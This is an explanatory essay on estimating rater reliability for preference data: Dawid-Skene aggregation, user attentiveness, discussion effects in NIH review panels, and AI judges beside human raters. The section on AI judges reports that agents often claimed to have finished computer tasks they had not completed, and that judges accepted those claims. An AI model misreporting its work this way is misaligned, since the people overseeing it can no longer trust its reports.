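A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same influence. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the raters' reliability and the right answers together, without a set of known answers to start from. For preference pairs, it works like this:

1. Use the votes as provisional answers. If two of three raters chose A, treat A as the better answer with a probability of 2/3.
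2. For each rater, calculate how often they chose A when A was probably better and how often they chose B when B was. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix.
3. Use the raters' rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 multiplies the evidence from each vote:

P(A is better) ∝ (share of pairs on which A is better) × (probability of each rater's vote if A is better)

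Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being better. A simple majority of the three raters would be right on 79% of pairs, while a vote weighted by their accuracy in this way would be right on 90%.

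The method needs raters who judge some of the same pairs, and enough labels from each rater. With only five pairs, a rater who is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right and so appearing at most 60% accurate.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. It treated a tie as a third possible verdict and weighted each pair in training, from 0.50 if the reliability-weighted votes were evenly split to 0.88 if they were unanimous. With direct preference optimisation, a Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The new labels alone gave 45.4% and the weights alone gave 42.5%, so most of the gain came from the labels.

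It is less clear whether the gain came from knowing which annotators were reliable. The method classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, and Huang and colleagues left ties out of training. Simply removing the pairs on which annotators said they were least confident gave 45.2% on Arena-Hard, about half of the gain, but a smaller share of the gain on another test.

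Results also improved on HelpSteer2, where the data don't identify the annotators. Huang and colleagues treated all the judgements at the same position in the list as one person's work, and found that scoring patterns differed between positions. But if different people fill the same position, its reliability score is a poor measure of any one person's reliability, and the gain may have come mostly from removing or down-weighting close pairs.

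This method assumes one true preference per pair, so it can count a minority's votes as mistakes, as can the reliability scores that Liu, Shi and Sun describe. For example, suppose six secular and four religious raters label the same pairs. Half of the pairs concern facts, on which every rater is right 90% of the time. The other half concern values, on which each group votes unanimously and against the other. The secular raters will match the majority on about 95% of all pairs and the religious raters on about 45%. The method will then almost ignore the religious raters, even on questions of fact, where they are just as accurate as the secular raters.

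Huang and colleagues say that the true preference is a statistical device, not meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the method still trains the model on the majority's choice. Before discarding raters with low scores, a developer can check whether they agree with one another. Two people who click at random will agree on half of the pairs, while two of these religious raters would agree on 91%.

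Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method that needs no overlap between raters. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. If one answer always comes from a stronger model, users who read carefully should choose that model more often than chance. Their formula is

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of choices the stronger model would win among fully attentive users, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. If μ is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated η of 0.5. The developer then trains only on choices from users with a high η.

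This could draw on a huge pool of people at little cost, but classifying each of them takes many choices. With 20 choices per user and a cut-off at 60%, a quarter of the random clickers would pass and 11% of the attentive users would fail. In their main analysis, Cai and Li also assume that μ is the same for everyone, so a user who prefers the weaker model because it gives shorter answers would look inattentive. They suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails, but someone would have to know which differences in taste to look for.

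### Training and discussion

Training raters can make one vote enough where several were needed, because one accurate rater can match a panel of less accurate ones. The annotators for BeaverTails agreed much more often after months of feedback from the researchers, although that feedback was teaching them the researchers' rules.

Annotators also produce better data when they have better information and tools. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the resulting reward model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the one the researchers started with. When they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, the gain was 1.1 points. When they also followed a detailed protocol, with search engines to check facts and AI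 tools to run code, the gain was 3.2 points. The three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points in quality, so the gap between the first two results may be chance, but the benefit of the full protocol is clear.

Discussion can also raise agreement, though in the mock NIH panels it did so only within each panel. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues analysed scores and videos from the four panels, which had 42 reviewers in all. Each panel assigned three reviewers to each application and discussed roughly the better half of its applications, and then all its members scored the ones discussed.

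| Krippendorff's alpha | Assigned reviewers before discussion | Assigned reviewers after | Whole panel after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Range restriction may explain part of the fall in agreement between panels, because only the applications that a panel discussed received final scores. Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, which allow a fairer comparison, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages widened from 0.71 to 1.31 points on the nine-point scale. With so few applications, this increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

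The recordings show how discussion can shift a panel's scores. On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score. Reviewers on each of two panels gave the same application an average of 3.0 before discussion. On one panel, the three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that "four is a very high score" given the concerns they had raised. All three changed their scores to 5. The reviewers on the other panel finished with an average of 3.0.

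After such a discussion, the three reviewers' opinions are no longer independent. If the alpha of 0.09 before discussion reflects the quality of the applications, the rise to 0.55 implies that the reviewers' errors now correlate at about 0.5, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability.

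Discussion is still useful when one rater has noticed something the others can check, such as a false claim or an unfinished task. A developer can get this benefit and keep the independent opinions by saving every rater's judgement before the discussion starts.

### AI judges beside people

AI judges can extend a few people's work to far more data than those people could label. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators checked a small set of preference pairs over eight rounds, and AI judges labelled similar pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. Automatic checks then extended the process to tens of millions of pairs, and the researchers kept 26 million of 40 million.

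In a test of the first round, labels from AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Combining human checks with AI labels saves a great deal of labelling, but it relies on a small pool of human judgement, and any taste the annotators share can affect millions of labels.

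AI judges often agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students and six AI models judged the same 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. The students agreed with each other on 77% to 80% of pairs, and the models on 90% to 96%. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90%. The answers came from 65 models of very different sizes, so many pairs probably had a clear winner.

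High agreement among the models could mean that they make few errors or that they make the same ones. The agreement between people and models helps to tell which. If errors are independent, all pairs are equally hard and ties can be ignored, the students' average agreement of 78.4% implies that each was right on about 88% of pairs, and the models' average of 92.7% implies about 96%. Students and models should then agree on about 85% of pairs, but they agreed on 83%.

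The shortfall suggests that the models share some errors. If the students' errors were independent of everyone else's, the models would be wrong on about 6% of pairs instead of the 4% that their agreement with each other implies. The gap is small, and it could also arise if people and models find different pairs hard.

Sun and colleagues found stronger evidence of shared errors when they tested 27 AI judges on their computer tasks. Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success, often because the agent claimed to have finished it. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. At least one judge was right on 99% of attempts, but voting doesn't identify which one.

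The best judge was right on 89.7% of all attempts but only 69.7% of the hard ones, most of which had divided the human annotators. A judge that always answered "fail" would have done equally well on the hard set. AI judges were least reliable on the attempts where human raters most needed help. A developer who uses human raters only when AI judges disagree will also miss the unfinished tasks that all the judges mark as passed.

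Chang and colleagues tested whether an automatic label could replace one member of a human panel. They told an AI agent to behave well, acceptably or badly in a conversation, so they knew which of two conversations was supposed to be better. Two small AI judges then removed the pairs on which they disagreed with this label. On the remaining pairs, replacing one of three people with the automatic label raised alpha from 0.383 to 0.496. On the unfiltered pairs, it rose only from 0.350 to 0.372, which could easily be chance.

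Chang and colleagues conclude that the automatic label represents the consensus better than individual annotators do. This may be true of the pairs that remained after filtering, where the label matched the human majority 85% of the time, compared with 73% before filtering. But the filter removed 31% of the pairs, so the result doesn't show that an automatic label can replace a person on every pair a developer might want judged.

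To find out whether an AI judge is good enough, a developer still needs human labels, though one per pair can be sufficient. Let p be the accuracy of a human label, which the developer can estimate from a sample of pairs with two raters. If people and the judge make independent errors, then

judge's accuracy = (share of labels it matches + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 84% and the judge matches 77% of the labels, its accuracy is 0.61 / 0.68, or about 90%. Estimating the judge's accuracy to within three points takes about 1,600 pairs with one label each. Using the majority vote of three raters reduces that to about 750 pairs but requires 2,250 labels. However, the formula will overstate the judge's accuracy if the judge makes the same mistakes as the raters.

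The number of different people matters too. One test is whether the AI judges agree with each person more often than other people do. In the TaP data, the models agreed with the three students about 0, 8 and 5 percentage points more often than the other students did. The average is 4.4 points, but with only three people, the 95% interval is roughly −5 to 14. If the advantage varied by a similar amount among other people, having about ten people judge the same pairs would narrow the interval to three points on either side. They should come from the population whose preferences the developer wants the judge to reproduce, because ten PhD students would only show how well it reproduces PhD students' preferences.
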